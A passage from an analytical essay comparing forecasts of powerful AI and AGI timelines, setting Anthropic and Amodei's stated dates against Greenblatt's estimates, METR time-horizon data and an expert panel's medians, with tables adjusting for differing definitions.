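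Sacher and colleagues also found that, among both Anthropic's staff and the general public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work expected higher unemployment. The link was about equally strong in both groups. Staff and the public seem to agree on how automation affects jobs but disagree about how much of it to expect. Karger and colleagues found roughly the opposite among their experts, who disagreed mainly about the economic effects of very capable AI. This may be because of whom they asked, since Anthropic's staff and the general public differ much more in their experience of AI than two groups of experts do.

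### Anthropic's dates for powerful AI

Amodei and Anthropic have dated powerful AI several times since 2024, with varying degrees of confidence.

| Statement | Date for powerful AI | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| *Machines of Loving Grace*, October 2024 | 2026 at the earliest | It could take much longer |
| Submission to the White House, March 2025 | Late 2026 or 2027 at the earliest | It "could" emerge then, and "will" be built before the administration ends in January 2029 |
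| Anthropic's post about the submission, March 2025 | Late 2026 or early 2027 | "We expect" |
| *The Adolescence of Technology*, January 2026 | Within two years, as the press read it | Amodei called a similar estimate a hunch in an interview |
| *Policy on the AI Exponential*, June 2026 | Mid 2027 to mid 2028 | "Likely", if current trends continue |

The firmest version of this expectation had weak support. Greenblatt points out in his piece for Redwood Research that Anthropic's post attributed the expectation to Amodei's 2024 essay, which made a much weaker claim. But Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, gave the same dates in an interview that the programmer Simon Willison quotes in *Politico: 5 Questions for Jack Clark*. In September 2025 Clark confirmed that this was still roughly the company's view.

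Fortune (2026) called Amodei's January 2026 essay perhaps his most explicit prediction yet, but it described the milestone as AI "as capable as all humans", which isn't how he defines powerful AI. Someone who read only the article might think his forecast was for a different milestone.

In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if AI's scaling laws held for another year or two. These laws describe how AI's abilities grow as developers use more computing power. The middle of that one-to-two-year range is around the end of 2027, 18 months after the essay. In March 2025, Anthropic had predicted powerful AI for around the start of 2027, then about 22 months away. So in 15 months, the predicted date moved almost a year later.

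By September, Amodei was more worried about the pace of progress. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He called on companies to slow down so that safety work could keep up. If they did, powerful AI could arrive later than he had predicted in June, even if he was right about the technology.

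### Greenblatt's 6%

In November 2025, Greenblatt estimated about a 6% chance that powerful AI would arrive by early 2027. He used Amodei's definition and spelled out what kinds of work it implied, so his disagreement with Anthropic is mostly about what will happen rather than what the term means. It is somewhat unclear how likely Anthropic thought its prediction was. Greenblatt assumed about 50%, but noted that words such as "could" might mean something closer to 25%, which is still about four times his estimate.

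His main argument was that powerful AI by early 2027 would require progress far above existing trends. He also expected delays after AI could do most engineering tasks. METR compares AI with good engineers, but automating all engineering at an AI company means beating the best engineers at the hardest tasks. Some remaining skills would probably be unusually difficult to automate. After that, powerful AI might take another one to four years, although he thought a much shorter gap was possible.

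Greenblatt was most sympathetic to the counterargument that AI could barely do software engineering by itself eighteen months earlier, so another eighteen months at that pace might be enough to automate it, especially as companies had hardly begun to train AI specifically for long tasks. He accepted that the trends he relied on were short and might mislead. But he thought that even if AI automated all engineering at AI companies by the end of 2026, powerful AI by early 2027 would still be less likely than not.

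The outcome will be stronger evidence about the forecasters if Anthropic turns out to be right. If powerful AI arrives in time, someone who gave it 50% will have assigned the outcome about eight times Greenblatt's probability (0.5 ÷ 0.06). If it doesn't, Greenblatt will have assigned the outcome less than twice that person's probability (0.94 ÷ 0.5). Greenblatt warned against changing one's mind too much over a single failed 50% forecast.

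### Where the prediction stands in December 2026

Powerful AI has not arrived, and "late 2026" is almost over. Greenblatt interprets "early 2027" as January through April, but he would wait until July to call the prediction clearly wrong.

Greenblatt's piece also included a timeline for 2026 that would fit Anthropic's prediction. In it, by September, AI would usually complete engineering tasks that take people many months and would make research engineers five times as productive. Greenblatt himself expected that by the end of the year, AI would typically complete only tasks that take people nearly a day and would make engineers about 1.75 times as productive.

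Progress has been faster than he expected but slower than the timeline required. He suggested halving METR's time horizons to estimate how long a task AI can do inside an AI company. METR's latest figure of up to 27 hours would then become about 13 hours, or a little over a day and a half of work, which is far short of many months. The conversion is rough and may be too generous, since OpenAI and Google found much shorter horizons on their own staff's tasks.

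The evidence on productivity is more favourable to Anthropic. Its staff estimated in April that AI made them four times as productive at coding, while the timeline required engineers to be almost three times as productive by June. But people often misjudge how much a tool helps them, and coding is only part of an engineer's job. METR estimates that the company's overall pace of progress has roughly doubled, which is also favourable to Anthropic.

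An earlier prediction by Amodei also came true late, if at all. In March 2025 he expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's own code in May 2026, 14 months later. It also describes a remaining gap between today's AI and a system that could design its own successor. Senior staff decide which problems are worth working on, a task much harder to hand over to AI than writing code.

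The prediction will very probably fail. Greenblatt wrote that even if events had followed the fast timeline through June 2026, he would have raised his probability for early 2027 to only about 15%. Events didn't follow that timeline. METR thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's newest models, could fully automate AI research.

Amodei's and Greenblatt's forecasts have moved closer together. Amodei has moved his dates later, while Greenblatt has nearly doubled his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. Greenblatt's spring forecasts still imply a date around 2033 or 2034, roughly six years after Amodei's range of mid 2027 to mid 2028.

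### Legg and the panel, adjusted step by step

Legg thinks minimal AGI is more likely than not by the end of 2027, while the median expert on the institute's panel gives 2050 for AGI. We can convert both forecasts into unconditional dates for the panel's milestone to see how much of this 23-year gap comes from definitions.

Neither definition includes physical work, so it needs no adjustment. The panel's forecasts are conditional on AGI arriving this century. Removing that condition moves the median expert's date from 2050 to about 2057, which widens the gap.

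The remaining adjustments make Legg's date later. The panel's AGI has to outperform nine out of ten professionals, not just match a typical person, and do so in every non-physical occupation, from tax law to radiology, although it can fail at a tenth of the tasks. The higher standard and the wider range of expertise might together add five years. If the first such system cost 80 times as much as human labour, and its cost fell fourfold a year, it would take two more years to reach the panel's limit of five times. It might take another year for a company to release the system and for most panelists to agree that it counts.

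These steps add up to eight years. Someone who accepts Legg's 65%, and thinks there is an 80% chance that all the steps together take eight years or less, must give the panel's milestone at least a 52% chance (0.8 × 0.65) of being reached by the end of 2035.

| Adjustment | Starting from Legg's forecast | Starting from the median expert's |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2027 or earlier | 2050 |
| Physical work | No change | No change |
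| Condition that AGI comes before 2100 | No change | About 2057 |
| Human standard and breadth | 2032 | No change |
| Cost | 2034 | No change |
| Release and agreement | 2035 | No change |

The gap is now about 22 years, almost the same as before, because the adjustments nearly cancel out. The allowances are guesses, but doubling them to 16 years would still leave a gap of about 14 years. The allowances may already be too long, since Hassabis expects AI to have the full range of human abilities by 2029.

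The panel also answered about half a year before Legg did, and AI has since improved quickly. In the spring, the median expert expected the best 80% time horizon on METR's tasks to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Panelists might therefore give earlier dates today, although their views on AI's long-run impact had shifted only modestly over the previous nine months.

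A simpler calculation doesn't require guessing how long each step takes. Suppose somebody accepts both Legg's 65% chance of minimal AGI by the end of 2027 and the median expert's 20% chance of the panel's AGI by the end of 2039. They can then give at most a 31% chance (0.20 ÷ 0.65) that the panel's AGI arrives by the end of 2039 if minimal AGI arrives by the end of 2027. So they would have to believe that AI which can do everything people typically do with their minds would probably need more than 12 years to outperform most professionals, become affordable and convince the panel. That is possible, but it would be a surprisingly long wait given how fast AI is improving. Most of the gap between Legg and the panel therefore comes from disagreement about how soon AI will reach these levels of ability.
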